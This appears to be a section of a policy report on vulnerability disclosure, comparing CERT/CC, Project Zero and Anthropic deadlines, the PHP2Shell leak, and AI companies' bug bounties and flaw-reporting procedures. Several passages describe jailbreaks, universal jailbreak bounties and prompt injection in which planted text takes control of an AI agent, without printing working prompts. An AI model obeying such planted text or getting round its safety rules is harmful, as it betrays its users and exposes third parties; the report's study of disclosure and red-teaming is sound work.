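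The catalogue depended on a US government contract that nearly lapsed in 2025. In June 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, reported a proposed amendment to a defence bill that would write the programme into law and give it a 15-member board.

### Forty-five days or ninety

CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It considers this a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It publishes earlier if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, and later if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It does not keep unpatched vulnerabilities secret because, in its experience, finders who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

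Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. From 2021 it allowed another 30 days for the patch to reach users. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team was dropping the extra 30 days. It now publishes the details on day 90 even if the vendor releases a patch earlier. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47, which leaves users 43 days to install it. A patch released on day 88 would leave them two days. The team has made five exceptions in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

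Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline and CERT/CC's 45-day deadline are both judgments about how quickly a vendor can fix a flaw. The difference may be partly due to who controls disclosure. Project Zero publishes its own discoveries and can wait as long as it likes, while CERT/CC mostly handles flaws found by other people, who can go public on their own if they grow impatient.

### Publication as the penalty

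Neither CERT/CC nor Project Zero can fine a vendor, and software licences commonly disclaim liability for defects. Vendors instead face the threat of publication. If a vendor misses the deadline, its customers and attackers learn about the flaw on the same day. This pressure does not depend on what a court would award, so a ruling like *Cox* would leave it intact. When the threat fails, users bear much of the harm because they are running unpatched software.

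*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) is the best-known evidence that the threat of disclosure works. Ashish Arora and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to measure how quickly vendors released patches before and after a vulnerability became public. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so once the vulnerability was public. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day while the vulnerability was secret, disclosure would cut its average time to release from 100 days to about 40.

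That study is observational, and its data come from a period before most software updated itself. Later figures are consistent with its findings. Ryan Schoen (2022), in *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, counted 376 vulnerabilities that the team had reported under its 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 93% of them. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The figures include no comparison group without a deadline, so better engineering could explain some of the improvement. Still, both kinds of evidence suggest that publication, or the prospect of it, gets patches out sooner. We can't tell from either whether a 30-day deadline works better than a 90-day one.

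### The EU's 24-hour warning

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has also placed a narrow legal duty to report on manufacturers of products with digital elements, such as routers, phones and installed software. Under Article 14, a manufacturer must report in stages once it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security.

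| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | Within a month after the fuller notification |

A later issue of *Policy Pulse* explains that manufacturers file these reports through a single EU platform. The reports go to national security teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than to the public. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

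The student's report about the router would not start the 24-hour deadline, because no attacker has used the flaw yet. From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, offer a contact address and repair vulnerabilities "without delay", again with no fixed deadline. Staged reporting is useful because manufacturers send a short warning when they know little and an explanation only when they know more. But the reporting duty depends on a malicious attacker, so it would not apply to a chatbot that gives parents a wrong dose. Many chatbots that people reach only through a website are probably outside the Act anyway.

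### 5,087 reports and 629 patches

AI models now find vulnerabilities much faster than people can repair them. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published these totals for the previous year:

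| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and patched about 12% of them. The other 88% are not all failures, because some reports were only days old, some of the directly reported findings may be false alarms, and the "real" findings include bugs that someone had already reported or that a maintainer does not intend to fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the company lowered three of its totals in November, mostly because many findings were duplicates of one another. Even so, the number of patches is small, and it is the most reliable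 figure in the table.

Human capacity limits disclosure at both the reporting and receiving ends. Anthropic says human review limits how many vulnerabilities it can report, and it has confirmed many that it has not yet sent to anyone. In June 2026, when the company had reported 1,596 of 23,019 candidates, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the backlog would take about 2.4 years to clear. By November Anthropic had more than tripled the number it had reported, but the number of unreported candidates had grown from about 21,400 to about 32,900, though review will rule out many of these.

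Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also noticed that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. He wondered whether Anthropic would follow its own policy. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious vulnerabilities were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension was considerate, but maintainers feel little pressure from a deadline that the finder doesn't enforce.

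Before Anthropic can reveal a finding, it publishes a hash of the details on the dashboard. When the full report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not changed the details since. This method would be worth copying for AI flaws, because a person who reports a dangerous chatbot behaviour could use it to prove later what they knew and when, without telling anyone how to produce the behaviour.

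### Are shorter windows safer?

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that the company would shorten its 90-day window for vulnerabilities it reports from 1 January 2027. The company's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives the details, which differ from both older policies.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero | Anthropic from 2027 |
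|---|---|---|---|
| Usual window | 45 days | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest |
| Under attack | Shorter, with no set number | 7 days | 7 days |
| More time | For hard changes, such as to a standard | Rare exceptions | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress, and longer for exceptionally complex repairs |

Anthropic will go to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response, instead of 30. Once a patch exists, it will usually wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details. Project Zero no longer waits after a patch, because attackers can now use AI to work out the weakness from the patch almost immediately, so the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. The two organisations seem to disagree about how much a 30-day delay still protects users.

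The main argument for shorter windows is rediscovery. If one model can find a bug, another probably can too, and its user may be a criminal. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker independently finds a given weakness, the risk is 26% over 30 days and 60% over 90. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the risks are only 3% and 9%, so shortening the window helps much less. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is becoming more common but does not give a rate, which is the number that would help most in choosing a window.

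The calculation also depends on the patch arriving on time. If a repair takes 60 days regardless of the deadline, publishing the flaw on day 30 reveals it to every attacker, when otherwise one might have found it, and leaves users exposed for a month.

Maintainers have reason to doubt that they can keep up. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley describing "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues on behalf of the software company Red Hat that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process built on people and trust. The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that a strict deadline might push a less serious bug ahead of a worse one someone else had reported, and that vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying.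 Partly for these reasons, Project Zero is shortening its window gradually, over 14 months.

Anthropic accepts that its new deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a pace before sending one project many reports. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites in June 2026 to give critical open-source projects a shared response team. The US government has its own coordination programme, Gold Eagle. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the programme's promises were overblown, but expected that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

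Silvanovich and Anthropic also disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Silvanovich leaves it out because a serious bug is no more likely to be discovered than a minor one. That may be true, but the discovery of a serious bug does more harm, and a maintainer with many reports and little time has to choose which to fix first. Anthropic's tiers make more sense for such a maintainer. They also contain a small loophole, because Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, and a maintainer who rates a bug "medium" instead of "high" gains 15 days.

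A 30-day disclosure window is easiest to defend for a company with a paid security team and automatic updates. For a volunteer project, its main effect may be to make more unpatched vulnerabilities public, unless the finder supplies a working patch.

### PHP2Shell: 55 days and a leak

A case from October 2026 shows how these deadlines would apply to a difficult repair. About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without an account run code on a server.

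Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that one of the flaws had been known since an outside audit in 2024. Work on it repeatedly stalled because the security team worked by consensus, knew of no way to use the flaw to run code, and feared that a fix would break other people's software. Then the security firm Calif audited PHP under an OpenAI programme. Barnes (2026) reports in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit, a program that uses the weakness. The team opened a formal advisory on 27 August and released the patch 55 days later. Proof that an attack was possible, and perhaps the prospect of publication, led the team to fix a flaw it had known about privately for two years.

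The PHP release was due on Thursday 22 October, and those who knew beforehand were under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until then. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, traces how the embargo failed. On 20 October an anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News. The user who wrote it removed it, but screenshots spread, and the security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user admits to the leak but denies knowing about any restrictions. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day.

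Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, covers a second dispute, over the software company Chainguard shipping the fixes to its customers early. Its chief executive justified this by pointing to reports of attacks, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. If so, somebody outside the circle had the exploit before the forum post, though Chainguard may not have known.

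People learned from the leak how serious the problem was, but not what to do about it. Daubois found that the most repeated advice, to switch off a particular setting, helped only with the other flaw, not the one he was discussing. None of the articles he read mentioned the temporary measure that the official advisory listed first for that flaw. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concludes that the feared wave of mass hacking was largely averted.

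A 30-day window starting on 27 August would have ended on 26 September, the day after the PHP team opened its first proposed fix. With Anthropic's 14-day extension, it would have ended on 10 October, and under CERT/CC's standard rule, on 11 October. The engineers completed the fix, which touched 390 files, on 18 October. All three organisations allow exceptions, and this case would have been a good candidate for one. It is therefore a reason to keep extensions available for hard repairs rather than to give every vendor 90 days.

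### What carries over to a model's behaviour

CERT/CC has handled AI cases through coordinated disclosure for several years. *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (Allen Householder and colleagues, 2024) draws on those cases. It starts from the view that AI systems are software, so the usual process applies, and then considers where that process is difficult to apply.

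Coordinated disclosure works well when the fault is in the hardware or software around a model. In January 2024 CERT/CC published a note on LeftoverLocals, a weakness in graphics processors from several manufacturers. It let one program read data that another had left in the chip's memory, including parts of a chatbot's answers. Researchers could reproduce the weakness on particular chips, and each manufacturer could work on its own fix. A 2020 note warned that attackers can use altered inputs to fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. That note was much harder to act on because no vendor could release a patch for the problem.

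The centre has since handled complaints about behaviour as well. In January 2025 it described a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safety rules, that worked by confusing ChatGPT about what year it was. In April it published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some of the companies then changed their services. Coordinators can evidently handle transferable flaws, which are flaws that several developers' systems share. This part of the model suits AI well because CERT/CC routinely shares a report with every vendor that might have the problem. The PHP leak shows the risk of sharing reports this way, since each additional company that hears about a flaw early could leak it.

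The assumption that a bug is reproducible holds only partly for AI. An engineer who follows the student's steps will get past the router's password page every time. The dosing error appears in 3% of conversations, so an engineer usually will not see it on the first try. A good jailbreak works often but not always.

Responsibility for a flaw is harder to assign in an AI product than in a router. A router has one manufacturer, even if that company bought some of the code from others. When a model gives a wrong dose, the error might come from the developer's training, from instructions that a deployer added, or from a web page that the model consulted. The deployer can quickly withdraw the product but cannot retrain the model, so a report sent to one company may need to reach both.

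The biggest difference is in verifying the repair. The student can install the router's update and try her steps again. With the chatbot, she would need about 1,000 test conversations without a single wrong dose to be 95% confident that the error rate had fallen from 3% to below 0.3%. Software vendors and finders also disagree about whether a bug is fixed. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero often had to contact a vendor several times to settle this, particularly when the code ran on the vendor's own servers, and that the outcome will no longer affect when Project Zero publishes. A fixed publication date would also suit AI flaws, because the public could hear about a problem without anyone having to agree that the model was repaired.

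AI developers have one advantage over developers of software like PHP: a company that runs its chatbot on its own computers can change it for everyone at once. A PHP patch has to reach millions of servers, and Barnes notes that it spreads more slowly than a browser update. AI developers lose this advantage when people download a model's weights, because they cannot update those copies.

The reason for secrecy also depends on the flaw. Vendors ask for time because publication helps attackers. The same concern applies to a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon, and some jailbreaks may justify a longer window than most software bugs because no reliable patch exists. But publishing the fact that a chatbot gets a dose wrong would warn parents without helping attackers, so the developer's case for delay would rest on needing time to check the report. A 45-day wait that protects router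 owners could, for this flaw, leave parents asking the chatbot about doses without a warning.

CERT/CC could reasonably decline such a report, because a wrong dose is not a vulnerability as it defines the term. The error would then have no coordinator and no CVE number that the rival developers could look up.

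## Bug bounties and disclosure policies of AI companies

If no coordinator takes the case, whoever finds the wrong dose has to report it directly to the company. Many AI companies publish a disclosure policy, which explains where to send reports and what testing the company allows. Some also run a bug bounty. Each company writes its own rules and chooses which flaws they cover. Most of these rules come from software security, so they are better suited to reports of stolen passwords than to reports of dangerous answers.

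### A survey of 264 companies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies with substantial AI products handle reports. They took the companies from nine product lists by the research firm Gartner. For each company, they searched the web, the main bounty platforms and security.txt files, the standard files that give a website's security contact.

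The researchers found 168 policies and divided the passages about AI into 422 pieces, which they labelled by theme. Two of them labelled the same 100 pieces independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.816 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the labels don't depend much on who applied them. The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies to see when companies had changed them.

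Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, not even a security email address. Another 21 (8%) listed only a contact, 16% had a disclosure policy but offered no payment, and 40% ran a bug bounty. The researchers may have missed a few channels, but an outsider trying to report a flaw would probably miss them too.

Of the 264 companies, 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 48% mentioned AI and 8% had no reporting channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. The data end in August 2025, and more than fifteen companies had already changed their AI rules that year, so coverage has probably improved since.

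### Stolen data counts, a wrong answer usually doesn't

Piao and colleagues counted 140 mentions of particular AI flaws in the policies and noted whether each policy accepted or excluded them. The table shows six of the flaw types.

| Type of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
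| Prompt injection (planted text that a model obeys) | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

These percentages are shares of mentions, not of companies. Most of the 264 companies did not mention jailbreaks, and if one policy that excluded jailbreaks had accepted them, the share that accepted them would have been 36% instead of 27%. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant and has such a policy, has fixed a prompt injection flaw.

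Companies accept a report most readily when it describes something that ordinary security rules already forbid. A researcher who finds that an email assistant follows planted instructions is therefore more likely to have the report accepted if it says the assistant leaks private messages than if it calls the problem a prompt injection. An AI system that recommends a wrong dose can't be reported as a security flaw in this way, because the error involves no theft or unauthorized access.

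Companies' own interests probably also affect which flaws they accept reports of. Google, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, says it accepts reports of model extraction because models often contain sensitive intellectual property. A company loses something valuable if a rival copies its model, but if the model gives a wrong dose, most of the harm falls on the family.

### Clear rules, silence and refusal

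The study sorts the companies into three profiles. It calls 46 companies (17%) proactive because they tell researchers what to do with AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in some detail which reports they want. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, mostly add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, which then included OpenAI, sent AI issues to a separate form or address and paid nothing for them.

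The largest group, 115 companies (44%), has policies that don't mention AI. For 49 of these companies, the bounty platform that hosts the policy has added AI categories to its submission form. A researcher can select "prompt injection" there without knowing whether the company will accept the report.

Piao and colleagues call the remaining 103 companies (39%) restrictive. The label is misleading for most of them, because 96 have neglected to set up any reporting channel and only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI. One of the seven, the bank Nubank, describes its exclusion as temporary. A law requiring every AI company to publish a contact address would be an inexpensive way to provide the missing channels, but it would not ensure that companies read the reports.

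### The mismatch with 320 incidents

The study compared the policies with actual harm using 1,130 cases from the AI Incident Database, running to December 2024, of which 320 were linked to companies in its sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation 15%, but only about 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports about such problems. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave much attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), which together accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

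The study states that "most" incidents concern content safety, but by its own figures content safety is the largest group, not a majority. The two categories add up to 41%, and another passage, which groups the harms differently, gives 47%.

The incidents are also a skewed sample. The database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot's racist answer than a security flaw that engineers quietly repaired. Bounties may be one reason the database contains few thefts of data or models. The comparison is good evidence that bounty rules leave out many of the harms that reach the public, but it doesn't show how a company should divide its budget between the two kinds of flaw.

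### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

Companies have only recently started to pay for reports about a model's behaviour. In 2021, Twitter ran a short contest with a first prize of $3,500 for evidence of bias in the software that cropped users' photographs. OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023 but put the content of model responses "strictly out of scope" unless that content had a verifiable effect on security, according to the technology news site TechTarget. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company yet had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers.

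OpenAI now has separate programmes for security, safety and biology, and Anthropic separates security from jailbreaks.

| Programme | What it pays for | Who can take part | Highest payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Vulnerabilities in its software and services | Public | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety | Mainly harmful acts by AI agents, leaks of company secrets and ways around account controls | Public | $7,500 |
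| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Approved applicants | $50,000 |
| Anthropic security | Vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code | Users of the HackerOne platform | The rules give no maximum |
| Anthropic jailbreaks (May 2025) | Universal jailbreaks on weapons of mass destruction | Invited researchers | $25,000 |

A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safety rules across many questions, not just one.

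OpenAI has raised its bug bounty rewards twice, in March 2025 and November 2026. The first increase took the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*). After the second, a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT normally earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can earn $100,000 before bonuses for well-documented reports and loyal researchers (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings also more than quadrupled on average, which may matter more to most researchers than the higher top payout.

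OpenAI's safety programme, launched in March, covers some problems that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers can report an agent (a model that acts for the user in a browser or another program) for actions that could plausibly cause material harm. If they report that text from a third party can take control of the agent, the attack must work at least 50% of the time.

This threshold makes triage easier, because an employee who tries such an attack five times will see it work at least once about 97% of the time. But the threshold also excludes some dangerous attacks. An email that hijacks an assistant in only 3% of cases would still succeed about 30 times if a criminal sent it to 1,000 people.

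OpenAI's safety programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The wrong dose meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, since an outsider can't know which repair would work. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* adds that the top payment of $7,500 is for severe problems that researchers can consistently reproduce. An error that occurs in 3% of conversations would be hard to describe that way.

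Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic asks people to email reports of these problems to a separate address, with enough detail to replicate them. Its bounties for jailbreaks have been by invitation. In 2024 Anthropic said it planned to open the first one more broadly later, but the 2025 programme and its successor still required an invitation. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) justifies the restriction on the grounds that a smaller group lets the company give timely feedback.

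### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft also mix security and safety in different ways. According to Piao and colleagues, Google had a separate Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program in August 2025 for ways of misusing its products. It judged reports by their probable impact and likelihood, and rejected jailbreaks. Google paid $17 million in bounties of all kinds in 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

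Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other company in the study, mostly to refine its payments. It also published a separate table of severity ratings for AI vulnerabilities. One type it described was an input that produces a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". The word "deterministic" seems to rule out an intermittent fault like the dosing error.

Some companies not known for AI were more open to reports about how their AI behaved. Skyscanner, a travel search company, gave researchers an example query for testing its AI for bias. This is probably easier for a travel company, whose assistant has a narrow job, than for the developer of a general-purpose chatbot.

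### Three days for a reply, no date for a repair

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to acknowledge a security report within three business days, but neither sets a deadline for fixing the flaw. Commitments on response times were more common in policies that mentioned AI (65%) than in those that did not (31%).

These targets don't clearly help someone reporting a wrong dose. OpenAI (2025) sets its target in a policy that excludes hallucinations and other model behaviour, and refers people to "dedicated channels" for those. Anthropic makes its promise to people who report potential vulnerabilities, and does not repeat it beside the email address for safety problems.

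The companies also control when a researcher can publish. OpenAI asks researchers not to share details while it works on a fix, and to agree on a publication date afterwards. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to keep even the existence of a vulnerability secret until they receive its written confirmation. Neither company sets a deadline after which researchers may publish regardless. Anthropic does set publication deadlines for the flaws it finds in other people's software, which gives the maintainers of that software much less control.

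OpenAI's biology programme is stricter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Keeping the prompts secret is easy to defend, because publishing a working jailbreak could help somebody make a weapon. But the agreement covers all findings, which is harder to defend, because a participant who suspected that the same method worked on a rival's model would apparently need OpenAI's permission to warn the rival. Anthropic's security rules are better on this point, because Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

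### Why companies leave harmful answers out

OpenAI's reason in 2023 for excluding safety issues from its bug bounty was that they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". SiliconANGLE (2023) attributes this wording to the bounty platform Bugcrowd. A bounty program needs some way to count bugs. If a company paid for every prompt that produced a bad answer, one researcher could reword the same question a thousand times and ask to be paid for each version, while a single round of retraining might fix all of them or none.

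Piao and colleagues collected other reasons from the policies. Eight companies mentioned a lack of demonstrable impact and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five cited reports that nobody could reliably reproduce, and four considered the risk low. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible.

The argument about the user's own session is reasonable when somebody tricks a chatbot into being rude. It fails for the parent, who did not try to trick the chatbot and whose child could be poisoned as a result of the session. It also fails when a jailbreak gives the user instructions for harming other people.

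OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept this last point, because both pay for universal jailbreaks in private. They solved the counting problem by defining success in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to ten fixed questions from a new chat. In medicine, a company could similarly pay the first person to find a language in which its chatbot gets more than 1% of a fixed set of dosing questions dangerously wrong. The difficulty of counting is therefore a reason to define the target carefully rather than to exclude all harmful answers.

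The difficulty of fixing a flaw is a weak reason to ignore reports of it, though a better reason not to pay for them. A company that can't fix a dosing error this month can still show a warning or stop answering that type of question. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track content safety problems through a dedicated reporting channel and share data with outside researchers, but they don't argue that every company should add these problems to its bounty.

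### Where the money sends people

Suppose a skilled tester has a month free and thinks she has a 20% chance of finding a critical vulnerability in ChatGPT worth $30,000. Her expected payment is $6,000. If she instead spent the month measuring dosing errors in several languages, and was sure to find one, she could expect only $750, assuming a 10% chance that OpenAI would make an exception and pay the full $7,500. The probabilities are invented, but the maximum payments are real. A tester who needs the income will look for the vulnerability, even if the dosing error would hurt more people.

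Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, or about 16 hours each, on the company's first test of its jailbreak filters, a bounty with a fixed list of ten forbidden questions. Without a similar unpaid contest for comparison, it's unclear how much of that effort was due to the money.

Bounties also fail to reward repeated checks, even when these would be useful. Under Anthropic's rules, only the first person to report a vulnerability receives a reward, and several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one bounty. This is sensible for a fault in code, where a second report adds little. But for an error that appears in 3% of conversations, a second and third independent measurement would be very useful, as would a new test after each update, and nobody is paid for this work.

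The company also judges the reports it receives. Anthropic decides at its "sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists, and OpenAI's safety payments are at OpenAI's discretion. Some discretion is unavoidable when rewards are voluntary, but the employees who decide whether a report is valid are the same ones who would have to admit that the product is flawed, and Anthropic's rules name no outside body that could disagree with them. This conflict matters more when employees must judge whether an answer is harmful enough to qualify than when a researcher can demonstrate the flaw, as with a stolen password.

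A parent is unlikely to take part in these programmes. Anthropic expects reproducible steps and a working demonstration for its security bounty, and the private programmes select people with relevant experience. A parent usually has only the feedback button, which does not commit the company to any action.

### Reports written by AI

Payment attracts bad reports as well as good ones, and language models have made bad reports almost free to write. Suppose somebody uses a model to produce 200 reports at 10 cents each. If one earns a $500 bounty and the other 199 are worthless, the sender still makes $480. If the company's engineers spend 20 minutes on each report, they lose about 67 hours.

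The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used on a vast number of devices, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wanted to remove the incentive to send poorly researched reports, whether or not a model had written them. GitHub, which hosts software projects, kept paying but split its bounty programme into a public and a private one in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

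Other companies have changed what they ask of researchers. Anthropic requires them to validate every vulnerability and may close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical. Piao and colleagues found two companies with rules on researchers' use of AI, including a requirement to disclose it. OpenAI instead offers a new bonus for high-quality reports, which pays more for a reliable demonstration.

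For ordinary software, the best of these responses is to ask for a demonstration, which an engineer can run to see whether it works. This rejects bad reports without excluding unknown researchers or good reports that a model helped to write. Asking for a demonstration is less effective when the report is about a model's behaviour. Evidence of a 3% error rate consists of hundreds of saved conversations, which a language model could also invent. A developer that stores its users' conversations could check whether the reported ones took place, if the report identifies them and the user agrees.

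A private programme would keep out much of the spam, but also a pharmacist who had never reported a flaw before. Ending payment would deter fewer reports like the pharmacist's, because the pharmacist wants the company to correct the dose and would probably write without a reward. Somebody who sends 200 reports in the hope of $500 would have no reason to use an unpaid channel.

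## Reporting forms and procedures built for AI flaws

Companies' bug bounty rules don't cover most wrong answers from AI models. Since 2024, several research groups have designed reporting procedures that also cover a model's behaviour. One group tried its procedure at a hacking conference, and another has put a reporting form online.

### Comparing a model with its documentation

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, in which a report must show that a model departs from what its developer has stated about it. The CVE catalogue, by contrast, applies one definition of a vulnerability to every product.

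The developer states the system's "intent" and "scope" in an extended model card. The intent is the system's purpose, with performance figures where possible. The scope sets limits, including known problems that the developer does not expect to fix within a year. One sample card is for a malware detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and misses 10% of malicious ones. A large customer whose detector missed 30% of malicious files could report a flaw.

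Figures like these would make the dosing error much easier to prove. Suppose the developer had promised that the chatbot would give a dangerous dose in no more than one of every 10,000 conversations about medicine. If that were true, a pharmacist who held 100 such conversations would have only about a one in six million chance of seeing three or more dangerous doses. But if the developer had said only that the chatbot "can make mistakes", three dangerous doses would just confirm what the developer had already admitted.

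To report a flaw, a user submits sample prompts and the outputs the model should not have produced. One sample is enough to start. The developer checks that the samples match the description, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope and violates the intent. It can also reject a report because the samples are biased, or ask for more data.

A user whose report is rejected can appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues want a panel because the developer may be the only party able to verify a problem, and should not have the final say. The panel would also protect developers from people who choose samples to support a political argument. A developer with confidential data that refutes a report could show the data to the panel without publishing it.

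Once a report is accepted, the developer's software would keep the samples and repeat the test periodically. This is one of the most useful parts of the proposal because it would catch a dosing error that came back after an update.

### 495 hackers and one open model

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this procedure in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants wrote 200 flaw reports about OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. They had put unachievable claims into OLMo's model card so that participants would have plenty to disprove.

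The judges asked whether each report was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it showed a violation of the model card. Volunteers took the participants' side in discussions and helped them improve their reports. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, so the trial tested how outsiders write reports and how a developer reviews them, but not the independent panel.

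The judges treated each report as a scientific argument and began with the quickest checks. They sent most reports back at the first stage because the problem was not significant enough. Usually, the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure rather than a pattern. Many participants came from software security, where one working attack is normally enough proof.

During the first day the judges introduced two levels of payment, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then began producing many single jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges refused his single prompts, and again when they changed the rule. He kept going, learned to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350, including two $500 payments and a $1,000 bonus.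 McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. This is only one case, but it suggests small rewards can keep newcomers involved while they learn to collect better evidence.

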